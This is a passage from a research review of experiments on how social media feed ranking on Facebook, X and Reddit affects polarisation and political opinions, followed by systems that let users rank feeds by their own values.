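People in the treatment group were more likely than those in the comparison group to engage with each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each cross-cutting post. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that changes to an algorithm can't fully overcome people's taste for agreeable content. The ranking may also explain part of the difference, because Facebook still ordered the like-minded posts by predicted engagement, so those that remained after the reduction were probably the most appealing. The extra cross-cutting posts came from further down the list, where people would be less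 likely to respond to anything.

### Removing advertisements, falsehoods or the whole app

Other experiments in the same project tested different changes and also found little effect. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and randomly offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off that platform for the six weeks before the election. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, and neither fall was significant after correction for the number of outcomes. For Facebook, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.062 to almost exactly zero.

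That range helps in judging the feed experiments, because leaving Facebook removes the ranking, the like-minded friends, the reshares and the arguments all at once. If removing all of them has an effect of at most 0.06 standard deviations over six weeks, a single change to the ranking is unlikely to have a much larger effect in the same time.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effects among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Parties aimed most presidential advertisements at their own supporters, and fundraising advertisements were the most common kind. Campaigns used profiles to find people who already agreed with them, much as companies use lookalike audiences to find likely buyers.

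In the most recent study, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced people's exposure to Pages, groups, websites and accounts that had repeatedly published misinformation. They cut exposure by about 70 per cent over three months and found no measurable effects on attitudes. According to the trade magazine AdNews (2026), this was true even of the people who had seen the most misinformation beforehand.

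Most exposure to untrustworthy sources came from accounts that people had chosen to follow, rather than from recommendations or reshared posts, which again favours selective exposure. Such sources made up only 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 23 per cent of users, or 53 million people, accounted for 80 per cent of the exposure. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by an outside researcher, warns that technology companies may use the study to clear themselves of blame.

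### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

In September 2024, five social scientists published a letter in *Science* about the chronological-feed experiment. As Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* explains, they objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for temporary changes Meta made to Facebook's ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The critics counted 63 emergency changes and estimated that these had reduced the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources by at least 24 per cent.

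The emergency measures altered the feed that served as the comparison. Guess and colleagues had found more untrustworthy content in chronological feeds, so readers could conclude that Facebook's ranking normally shows people less of it. The critics argued that the ranking may have done so only while the measures were in force.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use during the study, as their paper stated, and that another version of the ranking might have given a different result. They describe their experiment fairly, but they concede the critics' main point. A later study from the same project, in which González-Bailón and colleagues traced how posts spread across Facebook from July 2020 to February 2021, also supports the critics. Iyer reports that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell to almost nothing in the two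 weeks before the election, at about the time Meta was introducing the measures.

The criticism matters most for the finding about untrustworthy content. It matters less for the finding about attitudes in the experiment on like-minded sources, because Facebook ranked both groups' feeds and applied the emergency measures to both. The gap between the groups in like-minded posts stayed roughly constant throughout the three months, except during a technical fault on 2 and 3 November. Still, if the measures removed the most inflammatory posts from everyone's feed, the remaining like-minded posts may have been milder and less polarising than usual.

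Some critics objected more broadly to Meta's role. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but concluded that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Just Security's *The Meta Studies Nuanced Findings, Corporate Spin, and Media Oversimplification* accuses the company of distorting the results in its own favour when it presented them to the public. Neither complaint is a reason to think the measurements are wrong. The academics registered their analysis plans before they had the data, and Meta could not block publication.

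### Three months in an election year

The null results are precise, but they show only that three months of a different feed did not noticeably change the political attitudes of American adults during a presidential campaign. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's two academic leaders, told Marketplace in *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the results might have been different over two years or in a quieter period. In the autumn of 2020, people were also hearing about the election from television, radio and people they knew, and most had formed their opinion of Donald Trump years before.

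Participants had also used Facebook for years, which could have had effects that three months of a different feed would not undo. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This is mild evidence against effects that build up slowly, although people who joined in different years differ in many other ways.

For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources but did not increase it. Increasing exposure may not have the opposite effect of reducing it. Someone who has heard an argument two hundred times will probably not change their mind if they hear it fifty fewer times, but someone who has never heard it might be persuaded by the first fifty.

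The experiments also did not measure users' values. A change in how much a user values tradition would normally affect their opinions on family policy or religion, so steady opinions make a large change in values less likely. But the surveys asked mostly about parties, candidates and the election. A feed could make someone more attached to tradition or wealth without changing their answers to those questions.

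On this reading, the experiments count against the fastest version of the shaping account, in which a few months of ranked posts substantially change people's politics. They don't show that the feed served its users well, because a person whose opinions stayed the same for three months may have been seeing posts she cared about or scrolling past posts chosen for people like her.

### What people post

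Experiments on individual users also hold constant what other people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect of ranking. People learn which messages the ranking rewards and post more of them, which changes the posts available to everyone over time. Milli and colleagues likewise say the chronological-feed experiment can't capture "general equilibrium" effects, which appear only once everyone has adjusted to the ranking.

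The experiment was too small to give Page owners a reason to change what they posted. It reduced like-minded sources in the feeds of about 11,700 people, or roughly one in 20,000 of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month. A Page with a million American followers would have had about 50 of them in the treatment group, too few for its owner to notice a difference.

Suppose 10 per cent of posts were angry before Facebook introduced ranking, and the figure rose to 20 per cent as people learned that angry posts spread. A chronological feed would then show 20 per cent angry posts, while the ranked feed, which favours them, would show 24 per cent. An experiment comparing the two feeds would measure an increase of 4 percentage points, but the increase compared with a world that never had ranking would be 14 points.

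Clementson argues this but doesn't measure how much the supply has changed. A changed supply can affect Ruth's opinions only through the posts she sees, yet in the experiments, large changes in what people saw made no detectable difference within three months. For the supply to matter to her politics, the effect of the posts would have to accumulate over years or happen in some other way.

In *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, Törnberg (2026) accepts the findings of the large exposure studies but says that they "measured the wrong thing". He argues that competition for attention has changed how politicians, journalists and political movements behave, whether or not it has changed what voters think. A politician who sees that threats and enemies attract attention will talk about them more, and voters will have different candidates to choose from even if their own opinions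 don't change.

On either version, turning off the ranking in Ruth's own feed would make little difference to her, because the hen-keepers she follows would still have learned that their videos praising large families do better. This comes closest to the shaping account, though the ranking first shapes the material rather than the viewer. It would also count as de facto selectivity, since Ruth would see the videos only because people she follows for other reasons now make them.

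Testing the argument would require changing the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another's posts, such as all the users in some regions, and leaving it unchanged for others. Researchers could then measure what people post as well as what they think, for a year or more. Only a platform can run such an experiment. In 2020, some of the academics wanted to invent new kinds of intervention, but Wagner told Tech Policy Press in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that Meta would not agree.

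## Feeds switched on, switched off and reordered, 2023 to 2025

In 2020, Meta decided which changes its academic partners could test. Researchers have since run experiments on X without the company's help. Some paid users to change a setting, and others asked users to install a browser extension that rearranges the feed before it is displayed.

### X's ranking switched on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues worked with the survey company YouGov, which asked active American users which feed they had been using and randomly assigned each to one of the two. YouGov paid them $2.50 to stay on that feed for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

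Meta's experiment could only test the effect of removing ranked feeds from people who were used to them. On X, 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could also test the effect of switching ranking on.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
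| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, the ranking raised the priority they gave to Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Agreement that the investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable rose by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). The priorities score moves in steps of a third, so the first result is equivalent to about one person in seven swapping one priority for a Republican one. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction.

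Switching the ranking off moved the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. A small sample can't explain the lack of a liberal shift, because about three times as many people began on the ranked feed as on the unranked one. The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a liberal shift as large as the conservative shift from switching the ranking on. The two estimates add up to 0.14, with a margin of error of about 0.10, whereas equal and opposite effects would add up to about zero.

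Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

On all three political questions in the table, people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along. Perhaps the ranking had caused the original difference between chronological-feed and ranked-feed users, and had done so within weeks. But people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in many ways, so the match may be a coincidence.

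### What the ranked feed contained

Some participants also installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues had a language model label the posts by category, and a post could belong to more than one.

| Posts per 100 | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
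| From news organisations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

The ranked feed had only two or three more conservative posts per 100 than the chronological one, and it still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative. The drop in news was much larger. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, suggests that more radical voices fill the space left by traditional media. The experiment changed the whole feed at once, so the shift in opinion could have come from the extra conservative posts, the missing news or the extra time people spent on X.

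Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the ranking promoted whatever attracted attention, which happened to be conservative content at the time. In another country or year, the same formula might push opinion the other way.

### How influence becomes selective exposure

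Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the ranking off had no effect because the ranking had already changed whom people followed. At the end of the experiment, they recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had begun on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The ranking also led people to follow more political activists, and all of the increase was in conservative activists. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same accounts.

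Ruth could pick up new accounts in this way. In July, the ranked feed shows her a funny video by a campaigner for large families, and she follows him. In September, she returns to the chronological feed and still sees his posts because she follows him, so what began as the ranking's influence continues as selective exposure.

The same process could explain why Meta's experiments found such small effects. People who lost their ranked feeds in 2020 kept the Pages and groups they had joined during years of using those feeds.

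Other research suggests that people rarely undo such choices. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024) tracked about 900,000 Twitter users who followed accounts that spread false health information. Users dropped only 0.52 per cent of these follows each month, a rate at which 94 per cent would remain after a year. They were 31 per cent more likely to unfollow other accounts, but about 92 per cent of those follows would still remain.

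If followed accounts keep an effect going, removing them should weaken it. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two experiments on Twitter that tested this, with 494 and 1,133 people. Users paid to unfollow extremely partisan influencers felt 23.5 per cent more positive about the other party than a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They were also more satisfied with their feeds. This shows that followed accounts can have a lasting effect, but on feelings about the other party, which the ranking itself did not change in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

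The direct evidence that the ranking changed people's follows is thin. Only about 280 people in each group shared their account names, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. Gauthier and colleagues also compared what people's chronological feeds contained at the end, whichever feed they had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the ranked feed. People who newly followed conservative accounts can't explain all of this, because even if 3.7 per cent of people began to follow such accounts and saw nothing else afterwards, the average would rise by only 3.7 points. The rest must have come from people who already followed conservative accounts and added more, from differences between the two samples, or from chance.

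Opinions may also last without the followed accounts. Someone who reads in August that the investigations of Trump are a plot to stop his campaign may still believe it in October, even if nobody repeats it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch the ranking on for some people, switch it off again, and pay a random half of them to unfollow the accounts they had added while it was on. If only that half returned to their earlier opinions, the followed accounts would explain why the new opinions lasted.

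The ranking may also affect how whole audiences divide, which an experiment on scattered individuals can't measure. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates this with Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. Its model estimates which posts from politicians and news outlets each user sees, then which of those the user shares. When a chronological feed replaced the ranking for everyone in the simulation, users shared posts from a wider range of sources, and the audiences of different sources overlapped more. However, the model assumes that users never share posts from a source they didn't share the month before, so it leaves out the process that Gauthier and colleagues describe, in which a ranking introduces people to new accounts.

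### The 1,200 people who changed

The effects on opinion come entirely from the roughly 1,200 participants who had already turned off X's default setting. They were slightly older than the others, more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to remove these differences and got similar results, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who turn off a ranking may be unusually wary of it, or may know from experience that it affects them.

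These participants are still the best available evidence of what happens when someone first uses X's ranking, since almost everyone else was already using it. But they had used X before and already followed a set of accounts. A new user doesn't, so the ranking might influence them more.

Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the shift, while Democrats barely moved, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of preference drift, people move away from material they dislike, so Democrats should have become more liberal. They may have seen too little conservative material for this to happen. Conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent of the political posts in their feeds.

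YouGov asked about party identity and feelings towards the parties both before and after the experiment, but about policy, Trump and Ukraine only afterwards. Comparing the groups on those topics is still fair, because feeds were assigned at random. But without earlier answers, researchers can't measure how any one person's views on them changed, or check whether the people whose views changed most were the ones who followed new accounts.

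### Hostile posts moved up and down

Switching between X's two feeds changes thousands of posts at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reranked only posts expressing partisan animosity. Their 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign.

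When a participant opened the ranked feed, a browser extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political ones and checked each for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about one in ten of the posts that participants normally saw.

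The researchers left every feed unchanged for three days, then altered some of them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts to the feeds of a random half, taking them from other participants' feeds and choosing ones that agreed with each person's politics. The table shows how each group with altered feeds differed from its control group, with feelings measured on scales from 0 to 100.

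| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Removing and adding hostile posts moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, unlike the two switches in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. But the first change removed nine tenths of the hostile posts, and the second increased them by less than a quarter. Per percentage point of change in exposure, adding posts therefore had more than four times the effect of removing them. The added posts may have stood out more because they came from outside a person's usual feed. The estimates are also too imprecise to rely on heavily. The confidence intervals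 run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for removing hostile posts and from −4.79 to −0.17 degrees for adding them.

About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so not many of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything." People could still find the hostile posts if they scrolled far enough.

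In their experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues chose posts by what the posts expressed, whereas Nyhan and colleagues had chosen them by the politics of their source. Most posts from like-minded sources are not about politics, which may be why only the X experiment changed people's feelings.

The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, but the change in warmth had not. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended and did not measure it again. They also included only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

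### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method for much longer. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, selected three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered the feeds of people using Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a control group.

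The polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from each. The experience index covers whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. Both columns are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

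| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064* |
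| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

All five rankings reduced polarisation in the sample, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Chance could also explain the overall reduction, though less easily. Its p-value is about 0.02, but Stray and colleagues had registered ten main outcomes. If none had really changed and the tests were independent, at least one would still have a p-value that low about a fifth of the time. Trust in other people also rose slightly, which is consistent with a real effect. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not measurably change.

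Add News used a sample of the posts that the platform had recently served each user as a personal profile, and looked for news posts with similar embeddings. The user's history therefore determined the subjects. The researchers chose the sources, drawing a quarter from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right. If Ruth's feed were full of posts about hens, she might get a local newspaper's report on bird flu.

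People liked their feeds slightly less under this ranking and under Challenging Stereotypes, so a ranking can make people a little less hostile and still leave them less satisfied. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because news can be unpleasant to read and the added posts came from accounts people had not chosen to follow. In the unfollowing experiments, by contrast, people became more satisfied after removing accounts themselves.

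The effect on time spent differed by platform. People used X for about 0.3 minutes more a day, Facebook for 0.4 minutes less and Reddit for 0.2 minutes less. The increase on X was about 11 per cent, because the average participant spent only about three minutes a day there through the extension. Some gentler alternatives apparently held people's attention better than X's own ranking.

### Sizes and durations compared

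| Experiment | Time before final survey | Feelings about parties | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's ranking switched on | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X's ranking switched off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Hostile posts moved down | 1 week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer | Not a main outcome |
| Hostile posts added | 1 week | Other party 2.5 degrees colder | Not a main outcome |
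| Five new rankings | About 3 to 4 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Not a main outcome |

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted six months, but that includes a period before the new rankings began and some weeks after the last survey. The first two rankings started in early September and the other three in October. The last survey closed on 20 January, and only 3,739 people answered it. The main estimate also draws on a survey from the week before the November election, so it doesn't measure the rankings' effect at the end of the study.

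Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree change as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but theirs is a change in the gap between people's feelings for the two parties, and about half of it seems to have come from people cooling towards their own. Warmth towards the other party probably rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the change in Piccardi and colleagues' shorter experiment. The 1.5-degree change is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, although the full index passes the usual 5 per cent test.

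The longer experiment therefore had the smaller effect. The effect of such changes probably levels off quickly, since fifteen weeks of a gentler feed did not come close to adding the roughly 30 degrees of warmth that a steady 2 degrees a week would have produced. Exposure also differed. Piccardi and colleagues asked people to use X every day in a browser, and they averaged 44 minutes. Participants in the longer experiment averaged eight or nine minutes a day across all three platforms on their computers, and the extension could not alter what they saw on their phones.

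In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team calls a change of 0.03 standard deviations small. They expect the change would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would reach phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to post differently. Like Meta's experiments, the team's experiment was too small to affect what anyone posted.

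Gauthier and colleagues' null result on polarisation does not contradict the other two experiments. Their estimated effect of switching the ranking on is close to zero, but its margin of error is roughly 0.035 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's.

### Opinions and feelings, but not values

Gauthier and colleagues' results are the best evidence so far that a platform's own ranking can change what people think. They concern opinions about Trump and Ukraine and the importance people gave to particular policies. The other two experiments mainly measured feelings towards parties, and none of the three measured a change in basic values.

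Policy priorities come closest to values. A person who starts to put crime and immigration first may now value security more, or she may value it as much as before but believe, after weeks of posts about crime, that there is more crime. Schwartz's questionnaire could help distinguish these explanations, because a real change in how much she values security should also show in her scores on neighbouring and opposing values.

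Piccardi and colleagues asked their participants about personal values, using questions based on Schwartz's theory, but only before the experiment and not in the final survey.

Even if they had asked again, they could have detected only a fairly large change. If two measurements of a value correlate at about 0.53, as in the Dutch panel, the larger of their two experiments, with 727 people, could have detected only a change of about 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is almost as large as the rise in how much people valued personal security during Poland's first lockdown. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with 3,739 people answering its last survey, could have detected a change about half that size.

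## Feeds ranked by values that users choose

The researchers who reordered feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit decided what a better feed should contain, such as fewer insults or more news, but users could decide this themselves. Epstein and colleagues' audit suggests that X's ranking favours values many of its users care less about. Some of the same researchers have built a system that ranks X posts by the values each user selects. Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues presented it in April 2026 in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*.

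### Scoring posts and weighting values

The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's nineteen values. It uses the post's text, images and links, a definition of each value, and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. A score of 0 means that the post either doesn't express the value or contradicts it. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, with negative weights for values she wants to see less of. The system then calculates

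post's score = Σ(user's weight for a value × post's score on that value)

and shows the posts with the highest totals first. Posts with equal totals stay in X's order.

Suppose Ruth's feed contains two videos. In the first, a family cooks Sunday lunch from a great-grandmother's recipe, and GPT-4o gives the video 5 for tradition and 1 for self-direction in thought. In the second, a woman explains why she ignored her family's advice and designed her own hen house, and GPT-4o gives the video 1 for tradition and 4 for self-direction in thought. Tradition and self-direction in thought are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The table shows what happens if Ruth gives self-direction in thought a weight of 1 and tries different weights for tradition.

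| Weight on tradition | Sunday lunch | Hen house | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | Hen house |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Hen house |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | Whichever X ranked higher |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Sunday lunch |

A plain video about treating mites would score 0 on both values, so it would rank below almost anything that expressed a value Ruth wanted, even if she needed the advice. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that when people set their own weights, all four clusters of values became stronger in their feeds, because posts that express some value replaced posts that express none. A post making fun of churchgoers would also score 0 for tradition, so a high weight on tradition brings in posts that support it but doesn't penalize posts that attack it.

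### Whether people recognised their feeds

In the first of two experiments, 141 American X users filled in Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. A browser extension collected about 270 posts from each person's For You feed and ranked them by one value the person held strongly. The researchers showed each person the top twenty posts from this ranking beside the top twenty in X's order, without labels, and asked which feed contained more of that value. People chose correctly 76.1 per cent of the time. Each person did this four times, usually with four different values, and 37 per cent were right every time, whereas about 6 per cent would be expected to by guessing.

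| Value used for the ranking | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Caring | 89.7% |
| Concern for all people | 89.1% |
| Tradition | 82.4% |
| Societal security | 75.6% |
| Self-direction in action | 62.0% |
| Conformity towards other people | 47.1% |

Some values may be harder to explain. X's feed may also already contain so many posts about novelty and independence that ranking by those values changes little. The figures for tradition and conformity are rough because each comes from only 17 trials.

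In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, and the researchers varied how many sliders each person could move. People picked out their own feed 72.6 per cent of the time when they moved one slider and 61.5 per cent when they moved more. Assuming that people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise their feed, they recognised it in about 45 per cent of trials with one slider and 23 per cent with more. Nearly everyone cares about more than one value, so the lower figure is a better guide to how the system would work in practice. People can also recognise a feed without wanting it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used recognition to check that people's settings had a visible effect, not to measure whether the feeds served them better.

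Forty-seven people could move all nineteen sliders. The order of posts in their new feeds had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 with X's order, so about 53 per cent of pairs of posts were in the same order in both. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation is only weak evidence for this, because ranking the same posts by length might also produce a correlation near zero. X had also already selected all the posts, so the comparison doesn't measure how well that selection suited people.

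The sliders partly reflected people's own values. The average correlation between someone's slider settings and their questionnaire answers was 0.39. Sliders left at zero may have lowered the correlation, but people may also want a feed that doesn't match their own priorities. For example, someone who values security highly might not want to read about burglaries.

### A library of 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer users a longer list of 78 values. They gathered 145 values from six sources, including the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and studies of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped those that nobody could detect in a single post, such as diversity of content, then merged values that usually appeared in the same posts. A browser extension lets people raise or lower the weight of any value on the list and reorders their X feed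 within five to ten seconds.

The researchers interviewed twelve people who tried one of the six lists and then the full library, and ten preferred the library. Few came with particular values in mind. One noticed "obedient" on the list, thought of videos about traditional wives, and realised that she didn't want them. Ruth might likewise see a value on the list and recognise her own feed. Another participant saw a lot of politics after the first reordering, worked out which settings might have caused it, and changed them.

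In an experiment with 257 people, 44 could use the full library and the rest each had one of the six lists. People reordered their feeds an average of about seven times in ten minutes. Those with the library set weights for about 38 values, almost half of the total. Three quarters of them used "wisdom" and "usefulness", and 32 per cent used even the least popular value. Kolluri and colleagues take this as evidence that people need a large library. However, if people struggle to recognise a feed after moving two sliders, they may have little idea how 38 settings affect it.

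Many entries in the library are also not values in Schwartz's sense, which are priorities that guide a person's life. People gave high weights to "cheerful" and "quality of content" and low ones to "spam, reposts, bots", which are preferences about posts. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that without a clearer boundary, such a library could turn into a set of topic filters.

### What people ideally want to read

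People may choose values that they would like to have but don't act on. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested news recommendations based on such ideals. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one set of models on the answers to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

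In the main study, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the articles. The researchers then recommended one of the remaining ten to each person, using the person's predicted actual preference, their predicted ideal preference or random selection. People could accept the recommendation or take a random article, but the researchers had everyone read the recommended article afterwards to compare reactions. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models disagreed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

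| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The models of ideal preferences were more likely to recommend an article with personal finance tips, while the models of actual preferences were more likely to recommend one about a paternity scandal. People who got ideal recommendations said they would pay about 19 per cent more for the service, though nobody had to pay. A system trained only on clicks and enjoyment would have treated the scandal as the better recommendation for people.

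The ratings of feeling better off may be idealised too, since someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions will probably also say that doing so did them good. The study followed people through only one article and didn't check whether anyone saved more money or was glad of the advice a month later. Still, it shows that the articles people click on can differ from the ones they later judge to have left them better off, and that a recommender can predict those judgements as well as clicks.

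These ideals were also predictions from other people's answers. If Ruth had taken part, the models would have inferred her ideals from her reactions to the 42 articles and from the ideals of earlier participants who had reacted similarly, without asking her what she ideally wanted to read. Collaborative filtering can therefore assign people an ideal profile as easily as a profile of their habits.

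Platforms may have some reason to use stated preferences even if doing so reduces clicks. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts, covering seven major platforms, agreed that using survey answers about individual posts to help rank a feed can make users more likely to keep coming back.

### Users as feed designers

The twenty young Americans studied by Kim and colleagues showed a similar conflict. They had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. All twenty had engaged with low-quality news in the first task but gave such news at most one coin in the second.

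In interviews, participants took the algorithm's place. Each chose one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a young conservative), named the values that should guide that person's feed, and then ranked or removed each of fifteen real Facebook posts. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. The feeds they made resembled a ranking by engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did.

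Four people produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and ended up favouring posts that caught their attention. A system with data on each source's reliability could have helped them.

People designing a feed for an invented person may choose what they think others should read, and they might be less strict with their own feeds. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, which made it easier to beat than a real platform's personalised feed would be.

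### A fixed list of values

Users of such a system still have a profile built from categories that a researcher drew up in advance, as with the types in VALS, but they set it themselves and can change it whenever they like. Each of the nineteen values has a slider with nine positions, which gives more than a quintillion combinations, so two users are unlikely to have exactly the same settings.

Ruth cares most about animal welfare, but it isn't on the list, and she still can't add values. The closest sliders are for preserving the natural environment and for devotion to people one cares about, and a video of rescued hens might score low on both. She also has only one weight for tradition, which applies equally to videos about bread, where she may like it, and videos about marriage, where she may dislike it.

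Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reply that the list doesn't need to name every value, because most specific values are versions of the nineteen broad ones. They also suggest letting people describe what they want in ordinary language, which could handle conditions such as wanting tradition only in cooking. Kolluri and colleagues propose a marketplace where communities could add values. In their experiment, 84 people who had only one of the shorter lists named values they missed. The library covered about two thirds of these values but had nothing for some others, such as wealth or queer identity.

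Some values in Kim and colleagues' interviews are harder to add. Participants wanted balance between political sides, but a formula that scores posts one at a time can't provide it, because balance is a property of the whole feed. The library leaves out diversity of content for the same reason.

Because the list of values is long, Alexandria recommends values to its users. It starts each user with five. It then averages the embeddings of the values they select, subtracts those of any they reject, and suggests ten values similar to the result. The value that most people used, "knowledge, informativeness", was among the first five. People were probably more likely to use values they saw early, so even their stated values depended partly on a recommender.

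### Disagreement about what a post expresses

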